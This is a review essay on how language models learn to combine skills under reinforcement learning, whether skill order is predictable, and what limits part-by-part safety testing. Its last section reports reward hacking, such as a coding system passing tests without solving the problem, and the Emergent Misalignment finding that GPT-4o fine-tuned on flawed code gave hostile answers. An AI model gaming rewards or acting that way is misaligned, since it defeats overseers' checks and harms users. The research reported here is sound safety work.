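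The ability to combine skills also carried over to another task. In the number game Countdown, players use given numbers to reach a target, such as 99 from 95, 14 and 18. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills solved about 17 per cent of three-number problems. Without any further Countdown training, RL on single string functions raised this to about 20 per cent, and RL that included nested functions raised it to 35 per cent. A model trained on nested functions but not on the basic Countdown skills failed completely. Combining skills therefore seems to be partly a skill in itself, but it works only if the model already has the skills to be combined.

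### Chaining mathematics problems

*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a standard collection of 12,000 mathematics problems by making one problem depend on the answer to another. The first problem might be to find the sum of all n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The answer is 7. The composed problem defines X as this sum and Y as 6 less than X, then uses Y in place of a number in the second problem. The model has to solve the first problem to find the missing number in the second, but is rewarded only for the second answer.

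Xu and colleagues compared RL on 12,000 chained pairs with RL on the original problems, using the same number of training updates. On six ordinary reasoning benchmarks, a model with 4 billion weights averaged 30.3 per cent after training on pairs and 28.1 per cent after training on the originals. A 30-billion-weight model averaged 40.7 and 29.2 per cent. The smaller model also did better on longer chains after training on pairs, scoring 69 per cent on chains of three problems, compared with 40 per cent after training on single problems.

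Lengthening the chains in stages helped further. The smaller model averaged 28.1 per cent after training on single problems, 34.4 after continuing with pairs, and 36.4 after continuing with triples. Training on triples from the start gave only 29.8 per cent, slightly less than training on pairs from the start. The gradual curriculum seems to have helped, though it may not explain the whole gain, because the staged model also had extra rounds of training. More practice on the original problems would probably have added little, because late in training the model was already solving about three-quarters of them on every attempt.

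The gain from chaining depended on the link between the problems. When Xu and colleagues put two unconnected problems in one prompt, the average score fell to 24.8 per cent, below that of ordinary training. When they supplied the answer to the first problem, the gain disappeared. The trained model also mostly used the intended method. It reached the right final answer after getting the intermediate value wrong in only 0.43 per cent of the attempts they analysed.

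These results show that a pretrained model can learn to link problems it can often already solve. They are less informative about small skills, because a single problem in this collection may need several.

### When lessons in the parts are not enough

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) found much less transfer when training included no composed tasks. They used RL to train a 7-billion-weight model on two mathematical skills separately, then tested it on problems that needed both. One pair of skills was finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The composed task was to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. For example, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 equals (x² + 1)(x³ − 1), and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 equals (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

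RL greatly improved accuracy on many of the separate skills, often to above 69 per cent, but did not improve it on the polynomial problems that combined them. Most other combinations improved by only a few percentage points. The two largest gains were 7.5 and 15 points, and both shrank when Sun and colleagues replaced either skill with a similar one. They concluded that the two skills have to be closely related for training on them to help with problems that combine them.

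The test was demanding because Sun and colleagues deliberately chose problems that a model couldn't solve by applying one skill and then the other. For example, a pupil who has met common divisors only in whole numbers has to realise that polynomials can have them too, which neither lesson covers. Some of the separate skills also remained weak. RL raised accuracy on pattern matching only from 6 to 22 per cent, so combinations that used it would probably have failed anyway.

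In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) used questions about invented people. The two skills were recalling facts learned in training and using new facts from a text supplied with the question, and a composed question required both. For example, a question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a company's new chief editor. The model might have to find out from the text who the editor was, then recall the editor's business partner and that partner's occupation.

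Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned one model on the two skills separately and another directly on composed questions. The composed training included some sequences of relations, such as "business partner, then occupation", but not others:

| Composed questions | Taught the skills separately | Taught composed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence included in the composed training | 35% | 90% |
| New sequence of familiar relations | 28% | 76% |
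| Sequence with a new relation | 24% | 18% |

The separately taught skills mostly failed to combine, though the model taught this way did slightly better on new relations than the comparison model. When both models were then trained with reinforcement learning on composed questions, the one taught the skills separately improved far more and did much better on new relations. Models that had learned only one of the skills gained much less. A model with both skills improved noticeably after only 50 composed examples, and with less than 10 per cent of the composed data it roughly matched a model fine-tuned on the full set.

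Even here, each "atomic" question took two to five steps, using either remembered facts or the supplied text. So the model had already practised chaining facts, and mainly had to learn to switch between the two sources.

### When correct parts make a wrong whole

In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the models' own answers. A model solved the parts of a problem, and a fixed rule joined its answers. The model then trained on the result as if it were the correct answer to the whole problem. Models often learned to solve larger problems this way. Those that started by finding routes through single rooms progressed to routes through as many as 13 connected rooms, and those that started by adding numbers of up to seven digits progressed to much longer ones.

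The method depended heavily on how reliable the model was at the start. A model that solved 99.4 per cent of single rooms ended up solving 80.9 per cent of problems with two to 13 rooms, while one that solved 79.9 per cent of single rooms ended up solving only 19.4 per cent. The gap between them grew from about 20 points on single rooms to more than 60 on the longer problems. Both scores were below the averages of about 96 and 25 per cent that the models would have reached by solving each room separately, with independent errors.

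Getting each part right was not always enough either. Suppose a model adds 1160 and 2245 by adding the left and right halves separately. It correctly finds 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, but joining these answers without carrying the 1 gives 33105 instead of 3405. When Shin and colleagues kept such sums in the training data, the model improved at first and then got worse. Removing them restored its progress.

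In another task, the model had to find the longest run of one symbol in a string. Removing the faulty lessons left no correct ones about runs that grew when strings were joined. For example, the longest run is four symbols in 01111 and two in 11200, but joining the strings creates a run of six. The rule could only give the longer of the two original runs, so it always got such cases wrong. The model became accurate overall, but the average hid that its accuracy fell almost to zero when joining the strings lengthened the run by three symbols.

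### Why the studies seem to disagree

Whether training included composed tasks accounts for most of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues' models failed to combine functions after RL on single functions, just as Sun and colleagues' models failed to combine mathematical skills. The models that succeeded had practised nested functions, chained problems or questions that needed two sources.

The studies differ more in what a model had practised before RL began. Yuan and colleagues' model had practised only single functions. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) first fine-tuned models on arithmetic problems of two to five steps. They found that RL improved the models' methods only if it used harder problems.

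Composed examples before RL probably matter most when rewards would otherwise be too rare, because RL has little to strengthen if a model almost never gets a combination right by itself. Consistent with this, Shin and colleagues found that a short period of fine-tuning on composed lessons could prepare a model for RL, particularly on tasks where it rarely succeeded by trial and error. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) also gave a model composed examples before RL, by pretraining it on chains of simple symbol-rewriting steps. RL then taught it to solve new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

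The format of the training examples for each skill may also help the skills combine. In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025), a Qwen model first learned individual skills from reasoning written in a format designed to be combined. After further training on answers to tasks that combined those skills, it did better than models that had learned the skills in other ways.

A result from Krishnamurthy and colleagues supports GoodAI's expectation that a system will meet new problems with skills it already has. They taught models to solve arithmetic problems by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both. After RL on longer problems, the model that knew both methods chose the suitable one and solved at least 95 per cent of the problems. Models that knew only one method levelled off at about 60 per cent for forwards and 50 per cent for backwards. RL didn't produce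 a new method in any of the models, so their teachers could have listed in advance every method they would use. However, this was a small model on an artificial task.

### Training on parts against training on wholes

He, Li and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained one copy of a model with RL on atomic tasks and another on composed tasks, for the same number of steps. The tasks involved data structures, which are ways of organising information in a program, such as lists and search trees. A problem's length was the starting size of the data structure and, in composed tasks, also the number of operations. Lengths ranged from 5 to 10 in training and went up to 30 in the tests.

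The simplest composed tasks repeated one skill, such as a series of insertions. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on single insertions got better at those but only slightly better at a series. A copy trained on series of insertions improved at both.

He and colleagues then mixed insertions and deletions at random. Training on single operations now gave little or no improvement on chains in the Qwen model, a 7-billion-weight OLMo and an 8-billion-weight Llama. The Qwen copy trained on single operations did about as well as the original model, however often a chain switched between inserting and deleting. The copy trained on chains was clearly better at chains and about as good at single operations.

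The hardest tasks branched. To add 3, 1, 4 and 2 by halves, for example, a system works out 3 + 1 = 4 and 4 + 2 = 6, then adds 4 and 6 to get 10. It has to remember the first half's result while working on the second. The task that He and colleagues used was a more elaborate version of this and required four skills: splitting a list, summarising a single number, merging two summaries and recording the result. The original model and both trained copies were almost perfect at each skill separately. But on whole problems, the copy trained on separate skills was little better than the original model, and its accuracy soon fell to nearly zero as the lists got longer. The copy trained on whole problems did much better, though it also got sharply worse on longer lists.

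The copies trained on chains got more practice in the same number of training steps, because each chain contained several operations. This probably explains little of the gap, since the copies trained on parts had mastered the separate skills about as well. A task's structure also affects its difficulty. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models learning Countdown mastered calculations that divided evenly into two halves before deep, lopsided ones.

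Training on composed tasks also had limits. Fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions to chains worked well at the lengths used in training, but accuracy fell sharply on longer chains. It fell less with RL. When a new task needed a skill that the lessons had left out, such as dividing up points in two dimensions, RL on composed tasks helped only a little.

He and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which the Qwen model had to call software tools. An atomic request needed one call, while a composed request needed several, such as looking up the weather in a number of cities. Training on single calls transferred poorly to composed requests, but training on several calls worked well for both. Because looking up the weather in one city doesn't depend on the result for another, the pilot tested whether the model made all the necessary calls more than whether it could pass results from one to the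 next. A model trained only on single calls might have stopped too soon.

### How small errors become large ones

He and colleagues derived a limit on how often a system can fail at a composed task, based on how often it fails at atomic ones. The limit depends on the situations the system meets, where a situation is an operation together with its input, such as "insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3]". Let q(c) be the share of atomic tasks that present situation c, and e(c) the chance that the system makes a mistake in it. The average atomic error is then ε = Σ q(c)e(c).

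Now take a chain of T steps:

1. If the final answer is wrong, the system must have made a first mistake at some step. The chance of failure is therefore at most the sum, over all T steps, of the chance of a mistake at that step when there has been none before.
2. For each situation c, add up the chances of meeting it at each step when there has been no earlier mistake. Call this total n(c). It is roughly how many times the system can expect to meet the situation in one chain. The sum from the first step is then Σ n(c)e(c).
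3. Let the coverage factor, C, be the largest value of n(c)/q(c) for any situation. Since n(c) is never more than C × q(c), the sum is at most C × Σ q(c)e(c), which is C × ε.

So the chance of failure ≤ C × ε.

The coverage factor is at least T, the number of steps, because the values of n(c) add up to T and the shares q(c) add up to 1. It equals T only if situations occur in the same proportions in the atomic tasks as in the chains.

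Suppose a task has 50 steps and the system makes mistakes in 1 per cent of atomic tasks. With perfectly matched coverage, C is 50, so the system fails at most 50 per cent of the time. If mistakes at different steps are independent, it fails 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent, of the time. But if some situations are ten times rarer in the atomic tasks than in the chains, C is 500. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 500 per cent, which is uninformative because no failure rate can exceed 100 per cent.

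Poor coverage can cause many failures even when the atomic error rate is low. Suppose a system fails only in one kind of situation, but always fails there. If that situation makes up 0.2 per cent of the atomic tasks, the system passes 99.8 per cent of them. But if it makes up 2 per cent of the steps in use, and occurs independently at each step, the system will fail about 64 per cent of 50-step tasks (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

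Even with matched coverage, a system can get most of the separate steps right and still always fail the whole task. He and colleagues describe a system that inserts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on into a list and makes a mistake only on the last one. With 50 numbers, it gets 98 per cent of the insertions right but never produces the right list. No better general limit is possible without further assumptions about where the mistakes fall.

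The limit also assumes that a system performs each step as reliably in a chain as it does alone. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption can be badly wrong. With 10 per cent errors on single functions and matched coverage, their model should have failed on at most 20 per cent of nested pairs. It failed on more than 75 per cent, and its mistakes on triples suggest that it often didn't combine the functions at all.

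For branching tasks, there may be no such limit. A system that can work on either half of a list has to choose where to start, and a task with only one operation doesn't involve that choice. A system could therefore score perfectly on the atomic tasks and still have any failure rate on the whole task.

Good performance on whole tasks gives a simpler guarantee about their parts. The first step of a chain is an atomic task, and in many chains a mistake there ruins the final answer. A system that fails on 10 per cent of such chains therefore gets the first step wrong at most 10 per cent of the time. The guarantee applies only to situations that occur at the start of a chain, and it is again weaker for rare ones.

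### What a check of every part can guarantee

Testing each skill separately can find faults, since a system that can't delete an item from a list will fail at most tasks that need deletion. But passing every test doesn't by itself show that the whole system is safe or reliable. It is weak evidence about longer tasks unless the testers also know which situations arise in use and how the system behaves when it has to combine skills.

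Even with matched coverage, each skill has to be extremely reliable. To guarantee success in 99 per cent of 50-step tasks, the error rate on each step can be at most 0.02 per cent, or one mistake in 5,000. Inspectors would need about 15,000 tests in a row without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident of this. They would also have to draw the tests from the situations the system will face in use, which they may not know in advance.

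Testing combinations of skills would help, but the number of combinations grows quickly. In the warehouse example, an inspector could check all six skills and all 36 ordered pairs. A system with 1,000 skills has a million ordered pairs, and testing every pair still wouldn't reveal every problem with a task that branches. It would make sense to spend much of the testing time on whole tasks like those the system will do, and to use tests of single skills to find out why the system fails.

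A model that learned two skills separately may be unable to combine them, which offers some protection if the combination would be dangerous, but a little further training can remove that protection. Cheng and colleagues' model began to combine its skills after 50 examples, and Yuan and colleagues' model got better at combining numbers after practising on strings. A pretrained model has also been trained on many examples of people combining skills. Inspectors who found that a model couldn't combine two dangerous skills would have to test it again after any later training on tasks that combine skills, even in an unrelated subject.

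## Can later abilities be predicted from earlier skills?

If AI systems learn skills in a regular order, people could predict what a system will learn next from what it has already learned. In GoodAI's plan, the teachers would know the order because they chose it. A language model learns most of its skills in pretraining, where nobody plans the lessons, but those skills may still appear in an order that people can discover.

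### Two early theories

As developers train larger models on more text, the average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly, but particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains both facts by supposing that a model learns a huge number of separate skills, called quanta. The model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first. Each new skill lowers the average error slightly, and thousands of these small drops add up to a smooth curve.

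The theory assumes that the kth most common skill helps with a share of the text proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a constant. Once a model has learned the n most common skills, the error it could still remove is proportional to 1/n^α. Suppose α is 0.4 and every skill takes the same number of examples to learn. Ten times as much text then contains enough examples for about five times as many skills, and the removable error falls by about half.

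Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 parity tasks, each like the panel of switches and a light, with some tasks far more common than others. The networks learned each task fairly suddenly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average error fell smoothly. This suggests we could forecast when a model will learn an ability by estimating how often that ability would help it predict its training text. If a skill takes 10,000 examples to learn and helps with one document in a thousand, a model should learn it after about 10 million documents.

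The evidence from real language models is weaker. As models got larger, their predictions of most tokens improved gradually instead of in one jump, so for the theory to hold, each of those tokens would have to depend on several skills. Michaud and colleagues said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces. They also treated skills as independent, so their theory leaves out skills that build on others, as running builds on walking. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates how quickly error falls as training continues. But researchers still use it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies it to models trained on the same text several times, since repetition doesn't add new rare skills.

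Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, studied how competence at combinations of skills grows. They assume that understanding any short text takes several skills, which occur together at random. For example, to work out who feared violence in "The councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader has to interpret a pronoun, understand "because" and know something about demonstrations. They define a model's competence at a skill as the share of questions it answers correctly about texts that need that skill, and its competence at a pair of skills as the same share for texts that need both.

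Suppose a small model makes mistakes on 10 per cent of texts and a larger one on 5 per cent. If we join random pairs of texts, the larger model makes a mistake in at most 10 per cent of the double texts. If each original text needs five skills, each double text needs ten, which make five random pairs of skills. The same calculation therefore gives the larger model the same minimum competence on pairs of skills as the small model has on single skills.

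Halving the removable error takes roughly ten times as many weights and ten times as much text. After one such increase, a model should be about as good at pairs of skills as it was at single skills, and after two, about as good at groups of four. With 10,000 skills there are over 400 trillion groups of four, so a model that can handle even a tenth of them must be able to handle combinations it never saw in training.

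In Arora and Goyal's theory, every training text already needs several skills, so the model practises combining them from the start. The theory is therefore consistent with the experiments in which models taught single skills could not combine them. Its guarantee covers most combinations without identifying the exceptions, and it applies only to texts like those used in training. People therefore can't use it to determine whether a model has a particular unusual and dangerous combination of skills.

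### Mapping which skills help others

Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, measured how skills depend on one another. Their skill graph has an arrow from skill A to skill B if a model trained on both needs no more data in total to learn B than a model trained on B alone. For example, if a model needs 10,000 examples to learn B when it trains on B alone, but only 4,000 examples of A and 4,000 of B when it trains on both, the graph has an arrow from A to B.

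One of the skills they tested was writing questions in Spanish. They trained one model only on this skill, and another on an equal mixture of writing and answering questions in Spanish and English. After the same amount of training, the second model's error on writing Spanish questions was 4.1 per cent lower, although it had seen only a quarter as many examples of that skill.

Some links between skills were harder to anticipate. In three-digit addition, a model learned to find the ones digit in 32 per cent fewer training steps when it also practised finding the tens digit. A person doesn't need the tens digit to find the ones digit, so a teacher would probably not have planned the lessons this way. The skills that help a model learn another skill may differ from those a person would consider prerequisites.

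The graph also depends on how people divide the data into skills. When Chen and colleagues grouped one collection of instructions by type, the graph contained 97.4 per cent of the possible arrows, so almost every skill helped with almost every other. When they grouped legal texts by source, it contained only 3.9 per cent. In either case, a teacher would have little reason to prefer one order over another. Grouping a third collection by kind of task gave 42.7 per cent, so the order of teaching could matter more there.

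An arrow from skill A to skill B shows that A can help a model learn B. But a model that lacks A may still learn B with more data or in another way.

### An order nobody designed

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different language models acquire skills in the same order. It used 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, making a noun plural and naming a country's capital. It also used 38 composed tasks that chained simple ones, such as translating "hello" into French and writing the result in capitals.

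Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining. Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints per model, from up to the first trillion tokens of training, and recorded when accuracy on each task first reached 80 per cent. They then used a rank correlation to compare the order in which tasks reached this level across ten models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. The correlation is 1 if two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. With five tasks, swapping two neighbouring tasks in one of two identical orders lowers the correlation to 0.9.

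Across the 45 pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. The models Amber and Crystal had a correlation of 0.87, although one trained mainly on ordinary language and the other on a mixture with much more code. Models learned to copy strings and interpret simple pronouns early. They then learned to switch letters between upper and lower case, followed by word forms such as plurals, and then translation. Multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came late.

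Liu and colleagues call this order an "implicit curriculum". Nobody designed it, but the order in which some abilities appear during ordinary training is already fairly predictable. A planned curriculum would have to make development more predictable than this before people could credit it with an improvement.

The regularity depends on using a fixed level of accuracy. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the average correlation was 0.86. When Liu and colleagues instead used half of each model's own best score as the threshold, the average fell to 0.53, and with 80 per cent of the best score it was 0.50. They suggest that this is because a weak model can reach half of its best score while still failing at the task, as when its best score is 10 per cent and it needs only 5. This is a good reason to prefer fixed thresholds, but the higher correlation then shows only that models become competent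 at tasks in a similar order. They may not start to improve in that order. Tasks that a model never mastered also tied for last place in its order, which may have raised the correlations if the same tasks were too hard for most models.

In 54 of 76 cases (71 per cent), the composed task appeared after its parts or at the same checkpoint. In 19 of the other 22, it appeared before one of its parts, and in three it appeared before both. All three involved finding a first letter. The simple version of this task used a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composed versions used single words, so the simple version may have been harder than the composed ones. If so, these exceptions show how hard it is to test a part fairly.

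A model could learn a task that combines simpler skills late because it must learn those skills first, or only because the task is rarer in the training text. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists both composition and frequency among the rival explanations for the order in which models learn skills. The difference matters for control because withholding a simpler skill won't delay a dangerous ability that appears late only because it is rare in the training text.

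### Predicting a learning curve

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the learning curve of each composed task, which shows how accuracy changes during training, without using the task's own scores. For every task, they took prompts that the model answered correctly and averaged its internal activity just before it answered. This gave each task a vector, or list of numbers, and similar vectors suggest that the model handles two tasks in similar ways. They predicted the accuracy on composed task c at time t with a weighted sum:

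predicted accuracy of c at t = Σ wᵢaᵢ(t)

Here aᵢ(t) is the accuracy on another task i at the same time, and the weight wᵢ depends on how similar the tasks' vectors are. For example, if capitalising a French translation and capitalising a Spanish one have similar vectors, the method tends to predict similar learning curves for them.

They repeated this for 26 composed tasks in nine models. Each model's average R² was between about 0.68 and 0.84, where 1 means the predicted and actual curves have exactly the same shape. The average error in the predicted accuracy was between 7 and 20 percentage points.

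Predictions based only on simple tasks had larger errors for every model, with the average rising from about 11 to 24 points. R² fell less, and in the largest model it even rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, while the error grew from 10 to 24 points. This can happen because this version of R² ignores a constant gap between predicted and actual accuracy. If accuracy rises from 50 to 80 per cent and the prediction rises in step from 20 to 50, R² is 1, although the prediction is always 30 points too low. The simple tasks were therefore much more useful for predicting when a composed task would improve than for predicting how well the model would do it.

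The method can't yet predict an ability that no model has shown. Researchers can't calculate a task's vector until the model answers some examples correctly, and to predict the model's accuracy on the task at a given time, they need its scores on other tasks at that time. The method is better suited to filling gaps in the record of a training run than to forecasting the next stage.

A planned first stage can make some of these abilities appear sooner. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million weights on steps from formal logical proofs, then on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. On 17 of the simple and composed tasks from Liu and colleagues, it reached 80 per cent average accuracy after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model without the logic stage. It finished with 87.4 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for the other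 model. Each kind of model had only one full run, and the 17 tasks were those on which at least one model with a special first stage had reached 80 per cent, which could favour such models. The experiment measured speed and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the logic stage made the model's later development easier to predict.

### When a model has every part but not the whole

Even if a model usually learns the parts of an ability first, it may learn the whole ability much later or not at all. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented word endings. A model might be told that "-or" means big, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many, and that one big zud is "zud-or-um". It then has to give the word for many big wugs. The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the endings from the nearest example will answer "wug-or-um".

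Yang and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-2-7B, through pretraining. It first learned to copy the new word, look up each ending and produce combinations shown in the prompt. It could reliably pick out the missing combination only hundreds of billions of tokens later. Its accuracy at choosing among four answers rose above chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it began to write the right answer unaided after about 3.6 trillion. The study examined 16 series of checkpoints from various developers, and 11 never met the study's criterion for accuracy.

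A change inside the models was a more useful early sign. Yang and colleagues blocked the model's access to different words in the prompt and measured how much this affected its preference between the two answers. At first the ending in the nearest example mattered most, but in OLMo-2-7B the requested value, "many", became more important between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, long before accuracy rose above chance. No series that stayed below chance made this change permanently. The change didn't always give much warning, though, and in one of the older models it became permanent only after accuracy had begun to rise.

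*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring a model before RL to predict what RL can teach it. One measurement is full-solution support, or how likely the model is to produce a complete correct solution in many attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts therefore has about a 47 per cent chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts. The other measurement is primitive coverage, the model's accuracy on its weakest operation when it is told which operation to carry out and given the correct input.

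Qu uses these measurements to describe three situations:

- In amplification, the model has the parts and can already produce whole solutions, so RL mainly makes them more frequent.
- A composition-limited model has the parts but almost never produces a whole solution. RL may fail because it has no successes to reward, and the model may first need examples of composed tasks.
- An acquisition-limited model lacks at least one part and rarely or never produces a whole solution, so it probably needs more teaching before RL.

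If a model can solve a whole task but fails a test of the task's parts, Qu suspects a problem with the test or with how the task was divided. The model may be using another method, or it may have memorised the answers.

Qu tested the idea on three small language models with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. F turns 12345 into 23451, and G then turns that into 53451. The test problems used two to four operations, including both F and G. Each version of a model first learned from a different set of worked examples, and then went through the same RL on composed problems. The results for the Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion weights, were:

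| Lessons before RL | Accuracy on F alone | Accuracy on G alone | Accuracy on chains before RL | Accuracy on chains after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F, then 300 chains | 97% | 0% | 0.3% | 17.2% |
| F and G | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G, then 100 chains | 100% | 100% | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| F and G, then 300 chains | 100% | 100% | 75.1% | 98.8% |

This model and a Qwen2.5 model both mastered the two parts but did not learn the whole through RL. A Gemma model also mastered both parts and solved none of the test problems before RL, yet its accuracy rose to 47.6 per cent. Qu later found that the Gemma model had solved six of the 2,000 RL training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, which gave RL some successes to reward. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, it would more likely than not have failed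 all 9,600 attempts on the test problems, so a test of this size could easily miss the successes that RL builds on.

Testing only the parts would also have suggested that one model couldn't do the task when it sometimes could. The version that learned F and then 300 chains almost always failed when asked to apply G alone, but it used G correctly within some chains, and RL then improved this ability. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that testing the parts improves predictions when people already know how often a model finds whole solutions. The models were small and the two skills were artificial, but the results suggest that tests of a dangerous task should allow many attempts at the whole task.

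### What a system can do and what it will do

Even a correct forecast of a system's abilities doesn't show which ones it will use. If a hospital robot can reach the pharmacy by a service corridor or through a crowded ward, predicting its route requires measuring how often it chooses each one in situations like those it will meet.

The number of attempts also matters. A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. It can reasonably be described as able to solve the problem, but it will probably fail on any single attempt. Safety testers may care about success over many attempts because an attacker can try repeatedly, while an ordinary user depends on success in a single attempt.

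Yang and colleagues measured preferences and abilities separately. They compared the probabilities 17 models gave to the copied answer and the right one, and tested whether each model could write the right answer without being shown any options. The models that preferred the right answer were generally also the ones that could write it. But one small model preferred copying. Training almost eliminated its attention to the copied ending, yet it still couldn't write the right answer, so reducing a model's preference for an unwanted answer doesn't by itself enable it to produce a better one.

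No published study seems to compare a gradual curriculum with ordinary training and measure how well people can foresee what the resulting systems will do. *Exploring CausalWorld* (2024), a study of robot learning, lists the usual measures of a curriculum's benefit as a better start on the target task, less time to reach a chosen level, and better final performance. None of these measures involves a forecast, and neither do the experiments that trained models on the same data in different orders.

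The closest thing to a direct test is a study by Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*. They taught 207 people to sort drawings of bugs into "good" and "bad". One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs, and the other two were exceptions. Everyone saw each bug equally often, but some people saw the exceptions mainly at the end, some mainly at the beginning, and some throughout. Rubruck and colleagues used each person's answers to infer their strategy, and trained a small neural network on each person's exact sequence of bugs.

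| Order of lessons | People who learned the rule and exceptions | People who used the rule alone | Networks that learned the rule and exceptions | Networks that used the rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions mainly at the end | 65% | 22% | 51% | 19% |
| Mixed throughout | 44% | 30% | 41% | 40% |
| Exceptions mainly at the beginning | 19% | 57% | 29% | 58% |

The order of the lessons changed which strategy learners adopted, even though the lessons were the same. Nobody had to forecast the strategies, but the table suggests that someone who always predicted the most common one would have been right for 65 per cent of the people who saw the exceptions last and 44 per cent of those who saw them throughout. For the networks, this method would have worked best when the exceptions came first, because 58 per cent of those networks settled on the same incomplete strategy of using the rule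 alone.

Rubruck and colleagues could distinguish the strategies only because their test included the exceptions. Someone who uses the rule alone gives the same answers on the other six bugs as someone who has learned everything. A study of whether a curriculum makes AI systems more predictable would likewise need cases where different strategies lead to different behaviour, and would have to score forecasts on those cases separately.

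## What else does a system learn while being taught a skill?

A lesson rewards or corrects a system's behaviour, and usually more than one rule would produce the same behaviour. A child praised for an empty plate might learn to eat vegetables or to feed them to the dog. But the safety argument for a curriculum depends on each lesson teaching little besides the intended skill.

### Bonuses that a learner can collect for ever

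When the final reward is too rare to learn from, teachers often add a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate progress. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, taught a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant target. At first they gave it a bonus for riding towards the target but no penalty for riding away, and it rode in circles near its starting point. It headed towards the target for about half of each circle, so it kept collecting bonuses without reaching the target.

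The same thing can happen to a robot in a corridor. Suppose it starts three squares from a goal worth 10 points, and each move of delay reduces a point's value by 1 per cent. If the teacher also gives 1 point for each step forward and none for a step back, the robot scores highest by stepping forward and back for ever.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem:

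bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the robot's current situation, s′ is the next one, and γ is the discount, 0.99 in this example. The potential, Φ, is a score for how promising a situation is. Let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. The robot's first step forward then earns 0.99 × (−2) − (−3) = 1.02 points, and stepping back again costs 0.97. Measured from the start, the two kinds of bonus have very different effects:

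| Reward | Going straight to the goal | Stepping forward and back for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 9.80 | 0 |
| Goal, plus 1 point per step forward | 12.77 | 50.25 |
| Goal, plus the potential-based bonus | 12.80 | 3.00 |

The potential-based bonus adds exactly 3 points to both routes, so it can't change which one is better. When the robot adds up its discounted bonuses, the potential of each square along the way is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves −Φ of the starting square, which is 3, and a final term that is zero at the goal and shrinks to zero in an endless loop.

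Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policy, or way of behaving, is best, and that any other form may change it unless the teacher knows more about the task. They also show how to base the potential on subgoals as well as distance, which suits a curriculum of small skills. For the robot that delivers parcels, Φ could be minus the number of steps left. The robot then couldn't gain by repeatedly locking and unlocking the same door, because locking it would take away about as much bonus as unlocking it had added.

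The theorem applies to the best policy, and a robot that is still learning may behave differently. The theorem also treats the main reward as fixed. If a teacher rewards a coding system for passing tests, the system may pass them without solving the problem. Earning a reward in a way the teacher didn't intend is called reward hacking, and no choice of Φ prevents it.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

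What a system learns from one task can also cause unwanted behaviour in unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, and about 6 per cent of the time on a broader set fixed in advance. The original model almost never gave such answers.

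In one control, models fine-tuned on secure code showed no such change, so the cause wasn't fine-tuning on code in general. In another, models were fine-tuned on flawed code that the user had requested for a computer security class, and they didn't show the change either. The assistant wrote the same kind of code there as in the original experiment, so the harm seems to have come from what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

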